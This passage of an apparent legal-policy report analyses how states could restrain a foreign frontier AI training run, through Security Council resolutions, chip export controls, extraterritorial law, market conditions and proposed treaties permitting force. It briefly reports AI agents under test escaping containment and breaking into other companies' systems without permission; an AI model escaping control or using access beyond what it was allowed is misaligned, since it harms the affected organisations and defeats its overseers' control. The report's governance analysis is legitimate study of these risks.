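Most binding resolutions deal with a particular conflict. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council also began to write general rules, starting with one that required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. It declared the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace and required every state to:

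- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain these weapons;
- pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use them;
- secure related materials and control their export.

States had six months to send their first reports to a new committee. The committee can ask questions and arrange help, but it has no power to inspect or punish.

A similar resolution on compute could require every state to license training runs above a threshold, keep a register of large clusters and make operators protect their weights. It would bind State A from the day the Council adopted it, and most countries would find it easy to obey because they have no large clusters. It could also be in force before a run began, which matters because a cluster like State A's would pass Scher and colleagues' proposed cap in seven hours.

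A compute resolution could not simply copy Resolution 1540, which defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority. State A could take its company outside that definition by giving it a licence. The new resolution would need to say what a licence must require, such as testing or a shutdown plan, and governments would find that much harder to agree on than a ban on terrorists acquiring nerve gas.

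Resolution 1540 may already cover a small part of the problem. It requires states to control technology for designing biological weapons if a treaty or a national control list covers that technology. If tests showed that State A's unreleased model could guide someone through making a pathogen, State B could argue that State A must keep the weights away from non-state actors. This duty would not require State A to stop training the model.

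Several governments objected in 2004 that the Council is not a lawmaker. India said it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its parliament. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, doubted that a body whose permanent members all had nuclear weapons should legislate about them for everyone else, but it voted for the resolution. Another objection, based on the Charter's text, is that Chapter VII seems to be about emergencies, while a general rule with no end date resembles a treaty that no parliament has ratified.

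Supporters of this view reply that Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace", which can include a lasting danger as well as a particular war. In 2005 the German lawyer Stefan Talmon accepted that the Council could legislate, within limits set by the Charter. Practice since then supports his view. Nearly every state has reported to the committee, and in 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate for ten years. Countries that joined the UN after 2004, such as South Sudan, did so when the Council was already legislating.

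Pakistan's complaint is harder to answer for compute. The United States and China, which lead in compute, could write a threshold that suited their own companies. If the other three permanent members went along, countries trying to build their first large cluster would have to comply, though the rule would at least bind the United States and China too.

### Inspectors in one country

Iraq is the main example of the Council imposing disarmament on a single state. After a coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in 1991, Resolution 687 made a formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq accepting the resolution's terms. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme, and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would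 inspect the sites and destroy or remove the weapons, and trade sanctions would continue until Iraq complied.

The Council went further that August in Resolution 707, demanding that Iraq give inspectors immediate access to any site and halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. A later resolution required other countries to report sales to Iraq of equipment with both civilian and military uses. Together, these powers are roughly what an outside regulator of State A would want. State A would declare its chips, stay under a cap and admit inspectors without notice, and its suppliers would report what they sold to it.

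Two episodes from the weapons inspections in Iraq show how inspecting a data centre might go. Inspectors first visited a plant called Al Hakam in 1991, and Iraq told them that it made animal feed. Iraq admitted only in 1995 that the plant was a biological weapons factory, and the inspectors had it demolished the next year. A cluster is just as ambiguous from the outside, since the same chips can train a small model, a huge one, or no model at all. In early 2003, inspectors decided that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the 150-kilometre range limit because it had flown up to 183 kilometres in tests. Iraq disputed this but began to destroy the missiles. A cap in FLOP would produce similar disputes over measurement.

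The inspections achieved a great deal. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. But the inspectors had never been able to prove that nothing was left, and two permanent members had gone to war over the remaining doubt. Iraq also accused the inspectors of spying, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. State A would worry about spying even more, because an inspector might copy the model weights, which are the whole product.

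Iraq accepted inspectors after losing a war, but the Council has had less success with states that had not been defeated. In July 2006, Resolution 1696 used Article 40 to demand that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, including research and development. Enrichment can produce fuel for power stations as well as material for bombs, and Iran claimed a treaty right to do it for peaceful purposes. This is the nearest precedent for an order to stop a training run, since the Council was ordering a government to halt a technical activity within its own borders that might have been harmless. Iran refused, and it continued enriching after the Council imposed sanctions that December.

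### What the Council has done about AI

The Security Council was late to take up AI. Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023 and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. South Korea's president chaired an open debate in September 2025. That December, four members, led by Slovenia, issued a joint statement on AI's promise and risks. The Stimson Center welcomed the statement in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

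The meeting of 23 September 2026 was closer to State A's case. Puel's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) presents the reasoning of the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who called the meeting. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had also entered another company's systems without permission. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, thought this serious enough for the Council to take up. Because these models were under test and not yet acting for customers, the incidents are better evidence for State B than any misuse of a released product would be.

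The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France also argued that AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. This is a shrewd legal argument because the Council has already called the spread of chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace, and France would only need to extend that finding.

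The outside speakers asked for more than the Council's members would give. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and with systems that let states evaluate and verify advanced models (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The ban would fit easily into a resolution like 1540.

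The permanent members disagreed about whether the Council should have any such role.

- **United States.** Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structures", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported.
- **Russia.** Its deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls at the national level, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. That is the host-state view.
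- **China.** Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation and for companies to accept regulation by law, while attacking "certain major Powers" for trying to keep a monopoly on the technology.
- **France.** Barrot wanted countries to write rules together within the UN and strengthen oversight.
- **United Kingdom.** The foreign secretary asked for rigorous testing and for governments to be able to see what the companies are doing, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not propose a binding resolution.

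An informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Security Council Report had recommended such a group in March. On 24 November Latvia held another open debate, at which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for common baselines for advanced AI systems and for independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). India's ambassador wanted any use of these technologies in conflicts to respect sovereignty, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

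By December 2026 the Council had not declared AI training a threat to the peace or imposed any binding measure on it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published two weeks before the French meeting, found that the Council had hardly worked out what AI means for decisions under Article 39, and that it was built to deal with identifiable actors. That is a serious problem when a cyberattack is anonymous, but a smaller one for State A's training run, because the building's location is known and the government there can close it.

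Waiting for clearer evidence is risky because, as Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) warns, the dangers of new technologies may become fully visible only after large-scale deployment, when they are harder to contain. The report also found that divisions among the permanent members had limited what the Council could formally adopt.

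### The veto and the map of compute

A binding resolution needs nine votes in favor and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member can abstain without blocking the resolution, as China did when the Council authorized the use of force in Haiti. Under Article 27(3), a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but this rule does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto Chapter VII measures against itself.

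Much of the compute outside the United States and China is in countries that one of them would probably protect.

| Host | Who could veto | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| United States or China | The host | Debate, recommendations, or a general rule that both accept |
| Britain, France or Russia | The host | The same, though these hosts are more exposed to pressure |
| Close ally of a permanent member, such as Japan or Germany | The ally | Whatever the ally will tolerate |
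| Country where a permanent member's companies rent or own the chips | The companies' home government | Measures that spare those companies, or a deal with their government |
| Country with none of these links | Nobody with an obvious reason to | All of Chapter VII |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. Chinese companies already rent chips in data centres abroad, and American companies own data centres in many countries. A small state that hosts such a company's computing could therefore gain the protection of the company's home government.

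A permanent member does not always veto measures against a state it protects. On 31 October 1977, the United States, Britain and France vetoed broad sanctions on South Africa, but four days later they voted for an arms embargo. China supported sanctions on North Korea for years, then vetoed new ones in 2022. An embarrassed protector often accepts a weaker measure. For compute, that might be an order to admit inspectors instead of an order to stop.

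If the host state is the United States or China, the Security Council can still discuss its AI compute, because putting a subject on the agenda is a procedural matter that needs nine votes and cannot be vetoed. Since 2022 the General Assembly has also met to debate every veto, normally within ten working days. Under a 1950 resolution called Uniting for Peace, the Assembly can recommend collective measures when the Council is deadlocked, but neither these recommendations nor the debates bind the host.

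For the United States and China, Chapter VII works much like a treaty, since neither will be bound unless it agrees. It differs in how it ends, because a resolution with no expiry date lasts until the Council repeals it, and any permanent member can veto the repeal. Both countries would therefore probably insist on an expiry date. They could also protect a bargain against later vetoes, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. Under that deal, old UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no single member could block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, although Russia and China rejected the result.

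The most plausible use of the Security Council is to extend a deal to other states after the United States and China have agreed to it. If those two countries led the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose, a resolution could bind the states that stayed out, which a treaty could not. Without such a deal, the Council could regulate only the small part of the world's compute that neither country wants to protect.

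### State A with and without a veto

Suppose first that State A is a small country with no close ally among the permanent members, and that only its own company uses the data centre. State B persuades a Council member to call a meeting. The Council finds that the run threatens the peace, demands a pause under Article 40, and orders State A to disconnect the cluster from outside networks and admit inspectors. State A must obey even if it thinks the model is safe. If it refuses, the Council can freeze the company's assets abroad and stop all sales of chips and spare parts. Because the 100,000 chips are already in the data centre, these measures would do more to prevent another run than to end the current one.

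The main uncertainty is whether the Council would act in time. It imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait, but it took 112 days to pass its first resolution on COVID-19 after the World Health Organization called the disease a pandemic, largely because of a quarrel between the United States and China. State A's run lasts only 90 days. Inspectors also take time to arrive, and the first ones reached Iraq about six weeks after Resolution 687. Six weeks into its run, State A's cluster would have done about 1.4e26 FLOP, or 140 times the cap. An order to pause would therefore be much more useful than an order to inspect, provided that State A obeyed it.

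The evidence would also matter politically, even though Article 39 sets no standard of proof. In February 2003, the American secretary of state presented the Council with intelligence about Iraqi weapons that turned out to be wrong. Members who remember this may want to see test results from the model itself, and State A's company holds those results.

If State A were a permanent member with the same chips and the same model, nine members could still put the run on the agenda, and State A's ambassador would have to defend it in public. But if they proposed a pause, State A would veto it. The General Assembly would then meet within two weeks and might recommend a halt by a large majority, though State A would be free to ignore the recommendation.

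The veto does not make the run lawful. State A would still owe duties of care to other countries and its own people, and a government that vetoed even an inspection would struggle to claim that it was taking reasonable precautions. But the Council could not enforce those duties, so State B would have to rely on what it controls itself, starting with the next shipment of chips.

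## The view that other states can govern through chips, companies and markets

State B can decide what its own companies may sell without a vote or State A's permission. State A's company bought chips designed in State B, and it will probably want foreign customers for the finished model. Supporters of the fifth view would attach conditions to those dealings. State A's government could still let the run go ahead, but its companies might then lose access to new chips, foreign cloud services or foreign markets.

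International law leaves states largely free to use economic pressure. In the 1980s the United States stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut imports of Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and then banned all trade. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that these measures did not breach the customary rule of non-intervention, although the trade ban broke a 1956 commercial treaty between the two countries. State B may therefore refuse to sell chips to State A unless State B has promised to trade. Most states have made such a promise by joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules restrict export bans but make an exception for national security. A WTO panel decided in 2019 that it could review a government's use of that exception, but it left the government wide discretion. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), no panel has yet applied these rules to AI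 chips.

State B can fairly easily justify refusing to sell a chip. It would find it harder to justify controlling what a foreign buyer does with the chip after the sale, or how a foreign company trains a model that it later offers to customers in State B.

### A state's own companies abroad

Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The US Congress could, for example, forbid American cloud companies from hosting very large training runs anywhere in the world without a licence. A company that broke the rule at a data centre in Malaysia would face a fine in the United States, so no American official would have to go to Malaysia.

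*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* gives a rough idea of how much computing such a law could reach. The researchers searched for data centre projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool and public records, and checked every entry by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. They recorded each project's operator, meaning whoever ran the centre or provided its cloud services. Chip counts are rarely public, so they used the amount invested as a rough measure of capacity.

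| Home of the operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five of these projects but 48% by value, because they run the more expensive ones. The researchers combined this with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives 76%, the share over which Washington might claim jurisdiction by territory or nationality.

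That estimate covers data centres of all kinds. In Epoch AI's count of AI compute, the United States has about three-quarters and China 15%. If American companies run nothing in China and 56% of the capacity outside both countries, the American share rises to about 81%. The operators' nationality therefore adds less than six percentage points, which is little extra American power over AI compute as a whole. It could still be decisive in particular countries, since American firms were the only source of operator-linked investment in 26 of them.

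A state can have jurisdiction over a data centre without controlling it. The host state, the operator's home state and the customer's home state may all have a claim to regulate the same data centre. Which of them prevails depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the governments. For example, a country may build a data centre to be independent but still rely on an American company because no one else can run the software. The American government's control may also be limited, because the company's local staff answer to the host country's police.

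A company's nationality can also be hard to determine. In *Barcelona Traction*, the International Court of Justice treated the electricity company as Canadian because it was founded and registered in Canada, even though Belgium said most of its shareholders were Belgian. By that test, an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary is Malaysian. The US government can still give orders to the parent, which works as long as the parent actually controls the subsidiary's engineers and software.

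### Effects at home

Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory. *Extraterritorial Lawmaking* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2026) traces the doctrine's rise to a 1945 American case about foreign aluminium producers who had agreed to fix prices. The court held that American antitrust law covered agreements that were meant to affect imports into the United States and did so. In 1988 the European Court of Justice applied a similar rule to foreign wood pulp producers who had fixed prices for European customers. Most scholars now read *Lotus* narrowly, as allowing a state to regulate conduct that causes substantial harm within its borders.

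State B could use this doctrine to punish any developer, anywhere, whose system breaks into State B's computers. If an AI agent escaped from State A's cluster and shut down State B's hospitals, few governments would dispute State B's right to apply its law. State B has a much weaker claim over the training run itself, because nothing has happened in State B yet.

A European merger case helps State B a little. In 1996 the European Commission blocked a merger between the platinum businesses of Gencor and Lonrho, whose mines were in South Africa. The South African competition authority had not objected. A European court upheld the decision in 1999 because the merger would foreseeably have had an immediate and substantial effect in Europe. So regulators can sometimes act on an effect before it happens. But economists can predict fairly well how a merger of two large suppliers will affect prices,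 and the merged company was certain to sell platinum in Europe. State B would need comparable evidence about the likely effects of a half-trained model.

### Chips after the sale

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain chips made in other countries if the manufacturers used American technology. Advanced chipmaking always uses such technology at some stage, according to Völkerrechtsblog. A chip made in Taiwan with American design software can therefore need an American licence even if no American company takes part in the sale. A foreign company that ignores the rule risks losing its American suppliers and customers, and possibly its access to American banks.

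In November 2026 the United States extended these controls to the computing power that data centres rent out. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Southeast Asia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, said that companies should not escape existing limits "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main provisions.

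- The limit of about 760 H100s' worth of compute for Chinese companies also covers companies from other restricted countries, and suppliers need a licence only if they know that a data centre will exceed it. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.
- An operator that already has the chips needs permission before it starts providing that much computing to such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even if the operator took no part in the original export.
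- Any shipment of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American parent and the supplier reports the transaction. The United Arab Emirates also needs licences, with an exception for approved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
- Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are. If the centre will not tell them, the rule presumes that they know of a violation.

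The official limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. If the speed assumed for State A's chips is for 16-bit numbers, each chip scores 990 × 16, or 15,840. About 758 chips would reach the limit, and State A's cluster is 132 times that size.

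The limit on rented computing would still not apply to State A's run, because the company using the chips is local (assuming State A is not itself a restricted country). The limit depends on who gets the computing, so an unrestricted company's run can be as large and as reckless as its host state allows. The threshold does not cap training either. A Chinese company renting 757 of these chips at 40% utilisation would pass Scher and colleagues' proposed cap of 1e24 FLOP in about 39 days, without needing a licence under this provision.

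An earlier American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, came closer to limiting the amount of compute in each country. Most countries could have received about 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years before licence requirements applied. A government could have doubled this allowance by agreeing to match American export controls, and State A's 100,000 chips would have used up the doubled amount. The United States never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

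BIS may not have the power under American law to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. The agency had also asked Congress for a new law, which has not passed. Congress could remove this doubt, but the international objection would remain.

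The best precedent for that objection is a 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline. That June, the United States forbade European companies to deliver pipeline equipment made with American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so their American origin gave the United States no authority over the Europeans who held them. The United States lifted the ban in November. If the Europeans were right, the United States needs some other ground for controlling chips that a Malaysian company already owns. It could rely on promises the buyer made at the time of sale, or on the principle that a state may regulate conduct abroad that threatens its security. The security argument is stronger for a cluster serving the Chinese military than for one running a retailer's chatbot.

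Malaysia and Singapore reacted much more mildly to the 2026 rule. "We will comply," Malaysia's second finance minister said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, although one bank estimated that the restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off the country's growth in 2027. Singapore's government said that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Neither statement clearly expresses a belief about the law, though the United States could cite both as evidence that other states accept its claim. Governments that depend on American chips have other reasons to be polite, and the Commerce Department has also said that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

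### Conditions for selling in a market

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can take the model off the EU market.

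State A's run would pass 1e25 FLOP on its third day and finish at about 30 times that amount. But the EU AI Act does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, and a company that never offers its model in the EU has no obligations to the Commission. The Act can therefore give a developer a commercial reason to train carefully only if the developer wants European customers.

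One of the Act's copyright rules requires every developer that sells a model in the EU to respect EU limits on copying for data mining, even if the copying took place abroad. Copyright law is territorial, so a developer could otherwise copy books and pictures in a country that allows it and then sell the finished model elsewhere. Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, calls this a loophole. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, Stability AI argued that it had trained its model abroad. Getty later dropped its training claim because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Rättzén worries that other countries will adopt rules like the EU's, and that a single training run will then have to satisfy several conflicting laws.

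The EU has had to retreat from a condition of this kind before. From 2012 it made airlines that landed in Europe pay for the emissions of the whole flight, including the part over other countries. Its highest court had approved this in 2011, reasoning that the aircraft came under EU law by landing there. China told its airlines not to take part, and the United States passed a law allowing its government to forbid American airlines to comply. The EU then suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. A dispute with either country over AI models could easily go the same way.

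### Trade limits on states outside a treaty

A group of states can also write trade conditions into a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting them to non-parties. They also agreed to restrict products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The treaty placed no legal duty on non-parties, and a non-party could keep trading if the members found that it was meeting the limits anyway.

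Every UN member eventually joined. The trade limits probably helped, but they were not the only reason. China and India joined only after the members created a fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs.

The members of an AI treaty could copy the simplest part of this and refuse to sell chips to non-parties. Restricting products would be harder. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them. In 1993 they decided that a ban was impractical because customs officers would have had great difficulty identifying the goods. A medicine or a piece of software designed with a forbidden model would be just as hard to recognise.

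This problem affects one of the best-known proposals for governing AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the country's laws and enforcement met an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The paper used existing bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering as models.

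Under certification, State A's own officials would carry out inspections on its territory, which should make the scheme easier for State A to accept. It would also give State A a clear way to regain its access to trade. But the organisation would have to be willing to deny certification to the United States or China, and its other members would then have to stop buying many things they need. The scheme would not cover military AI.

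### Foreign rule without a vote

When State B regulates people in State A, it applies rules that they had no vote on. Criddle and Fox-Decent acknowledge the criticism that regulating foreigners abroad undermines a people's right to self-determination, which includes the right to choose its own laws. On a strict version of this argument, such a law is wrongful even if it is well meant and never enforced, because people feel pressure to obey a rule they had no part in making. The argument still allows a state to regulate its own nationals abroad and to apply rules that the foreign country has accepted as international law.

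This is a serious objection to an American rule about how a Malaysian company uses the chips it owns. It hardly affects an American rule for American cloud companies, and a supplier that refuses to sell is not governing anyone. If State B required a safety assessment before licensing further use of its chips, it could argue that it was applying the customary duty of care that State A already owes its neighbours. No custom supports a cap measured in FLOP, so State B could not defend one in this way.

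People in State B have no vote in State A either, and they would depend on State A's goodwill if it alone could make rules for the run. Criddle and Fox-Decent accept both complaints. They would require states with overlapping authority to share information and negotiate in good faith, and to go to a mediator or a court if that fails. They concede that states only partly follow this in practice, and that most international lawyers think a state may consider foreign interests but does not have to. By their standard, the United States handled its chip rule badly, because the rule took effect on the day it was published and the 60 days for public comment began only then.

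### Conflicting orders to one company

A company that operates in two countries may receive conflicting orders from their governments. In 1965 the American government told the Fruehauf company to stop its French subsidiary from delivering trailers bound for China. A French court responded by appointing an administrator to run the subsidiary and fulfil the contract. State A could do something similar if State B told a foreign cloud company to cut off a customer in State A.

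When laws conflict, companies often obey whichever government can harm them more. Since 1996 the EU has had a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, many European companies left Iran anyway because they could not afford to lose the American market. Conflicting laws are therefore a smaller problem for a powerful state than for a weak one.

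### Unequal power, and how long it lasts

State A cannot put much pressure on the United States by refusing to sell it anything. Völkerrechtsblog objects that the US government decides which countries may buy advanced chips and that the affected countries have no right to an explanation or an appeal. It proposes published criteria, a say for those countries and some form of review as minimum conditions. It admits that any such system would still sort countries into groups and that technologically advanced countries would have the most influence over the criteria.

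The rule of November 2026 partly supports this complaint. According to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Southeast Asian cloud companies need a licence for new chips, while American companies operating there are exempt if suppliers report the shipments. The US government can reply that American companies are easier for it to supervise, and the limit on renting to Chinese companies applies to them too. The exemption still gives American companies an advantage over their Malaysian competitors.

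American power over chips could also weaken. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* found American-designed chips in every AI project for which it had chip data, but it warns that other countries may switch to substitutes. China already makes some of its own AI chips. If countries do switch, the paper suggests, the companies operating data centres could become a more important source of influence.

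A country that only designs its own chips would still be exposed to American controls, because it would need a factory to make them. The November rule requires a licence when factories supply certain advanced chips to designers that the United States has not approved or authorised. State A would therefore have to manufacture the chips as well, or buy them from a country outside American control. Every new restriction makes investing in manufacturing more attractive. State B would do better to reserve its controls for a few serious risks and persuade other supplier countries to adopt the same ones. Conditions on market access should remain effective for longer, since a country that makes all its own chips may still want foreign customers.

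### State A, with a local company and then a foreign one

State B would have more influence over the run if a State B cloud company operated the data centre and rented the chips to the local developer.

| Source of authority | Local company operates the data centre | State B company operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | No link | State B can order its company to stop serving the developer |
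| Effects | Weak before release, strong if the system does damage in State B | The same |
| Chip controls | State B can block new chips, but the installed ones keep working | State B can also enforce licence conditions against its own company |
| Market access | The developer has duties in the EU if it offers the model there | The same |
| Treaty trade limits | Members stop selling chips to State A | Members can also order their companies to leave |

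If the company is local, State B should have acted when the company ordered its chips. It could have made the sale conditional on a promise to complete a safety assessment before any very large run, and refused further sales if the company broke that promise. Once the run has started, State B can only threaten to block the company's next chip purchase and its future sales. That may persuade a company with long-term plans, but not one that expects this model to make it rich.

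State B has much more control if one of its own companies operates the cluster. It could pass a law in advance requiring its cloud companies to suspend any unlicensed run before it reaches a given size. The operator already knows how many chips a customer is renting and for how long, so it can estimate the size of a run without reading the customer's data or relying on monitoring built into the chips. The operator could cut off State A's developer within the seven hours the cluster needs to reach 1e24 FLOP.

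State A could respond by forbidding the operator to cut off local customers, or by sending police to take over the building. The operator might then claim compensation under an investment treaty, and local engineers would have to get the cluster working without the operator's help. Next time, State A would probably choose a local operator, or one from a third country, State C, without such a law. State B would then have to persuade State C to pass the same law. Meanwhile, State B could only refuse to send new chips and wait for the old ones to wear out.

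## The view that force is permitted as a last resort

According to the sixth view, other states may lawfully destroy the chips in State A's data centre if the danger is grave enough and milder measures have failed. State B can refuse to sell State A any more chips, but the 100,000 already installed will work for years unless they are destroyed, which a few missiles could do in minutes.

This is the hardest of the six views to reconcile with the UN Charter. A state may use force on another's territory only in self-defence, with the host's consent, or with the Security Council's authorisation, and training a model does not look like an attack. Supporters reply that if a superintelligence could kill everyone, a state that waits for the attack will be too late to defend its people.

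### The draft treaties of 2025

The clearest legal text setting out this view is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In the draft's introduction, its writers admit that they are "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration for experts to improve.

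Article IV bans training runs above 1e24 FLOP and limits post-training (further training of an existing model) to 1e23 FLOP. Governments must report runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP in advance to a new international agency, which can refuse permission or order a pause. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared building that the agency can inspect.

Under Article VI, members normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties, and they are largely free to refuse. Article I goes further by reserving even the ownership of potentially dangerous AI chips to members. It would therefore deny State A the use of chips it has already paid for.

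Article XII authorises "Protective Actions" against any state or other actor, "whether a Party or a non-Party", if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. The article cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the threat.

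The draft requires Protective Actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the attacking state must publicly explain its purpose and what would make it stop. That state may not annex territory or overthrow the government. An Executive Council reviews each action, but a member can act without the council's approval.

Two other provisions weaken these limits. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an attacker would need evidence only of the size of State A's run. Members must try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council before using force, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A 90-day run is arguably time-sensitive from the start, so this exception could cover almost every case.

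In their November 2025 version, Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, repeat Article XII almost word for word, including the reference to Article 51, but change who supervises it. The earlier draft has a 15-member council, made up of the Security Council's permanent members and ten elected states, which decides most matters by majority. In the later version, the council starts with only the United States and China and approves inspections by consensus. If its reviews of Protective Actions also need consensus, either country could prevent a finding against itself.

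Scher and colleagues cite three precedents: Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges; the air strikes on Iran in June 2025; and Operation Desert Fox, in which the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed UN inspectors. These cases show that states sometimes use force against dangerous technology, but they are poor evidence that the law allows it. No government has officially admitted to Stuxnet, and the United States and Britain defended Desert Fox by citing earlier Security Council resolutions, an argument that Russia and China rejected. Scher and colleagues also cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but it gives the power to authorize force to the Security Council, not to individual states.

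### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten sabotage even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that if one state seems close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals will disrupt the project, perhaps by secretly degrading its training runs at first, and ultimately by attacking its data centres. They think every government can foresee this, so none will dare to seek such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep this deterrence stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and give rivals some view of what happens inside them.

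This is mainly a prediction about behaviour, and it could come true even if the sabotage were illegal. But the Charter also prohibits *threats* of force. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government that announced it would bomb any data centre above a certain size could therefore break the law without firing anything. (Sabotage that falls short of force comes under other rules.)

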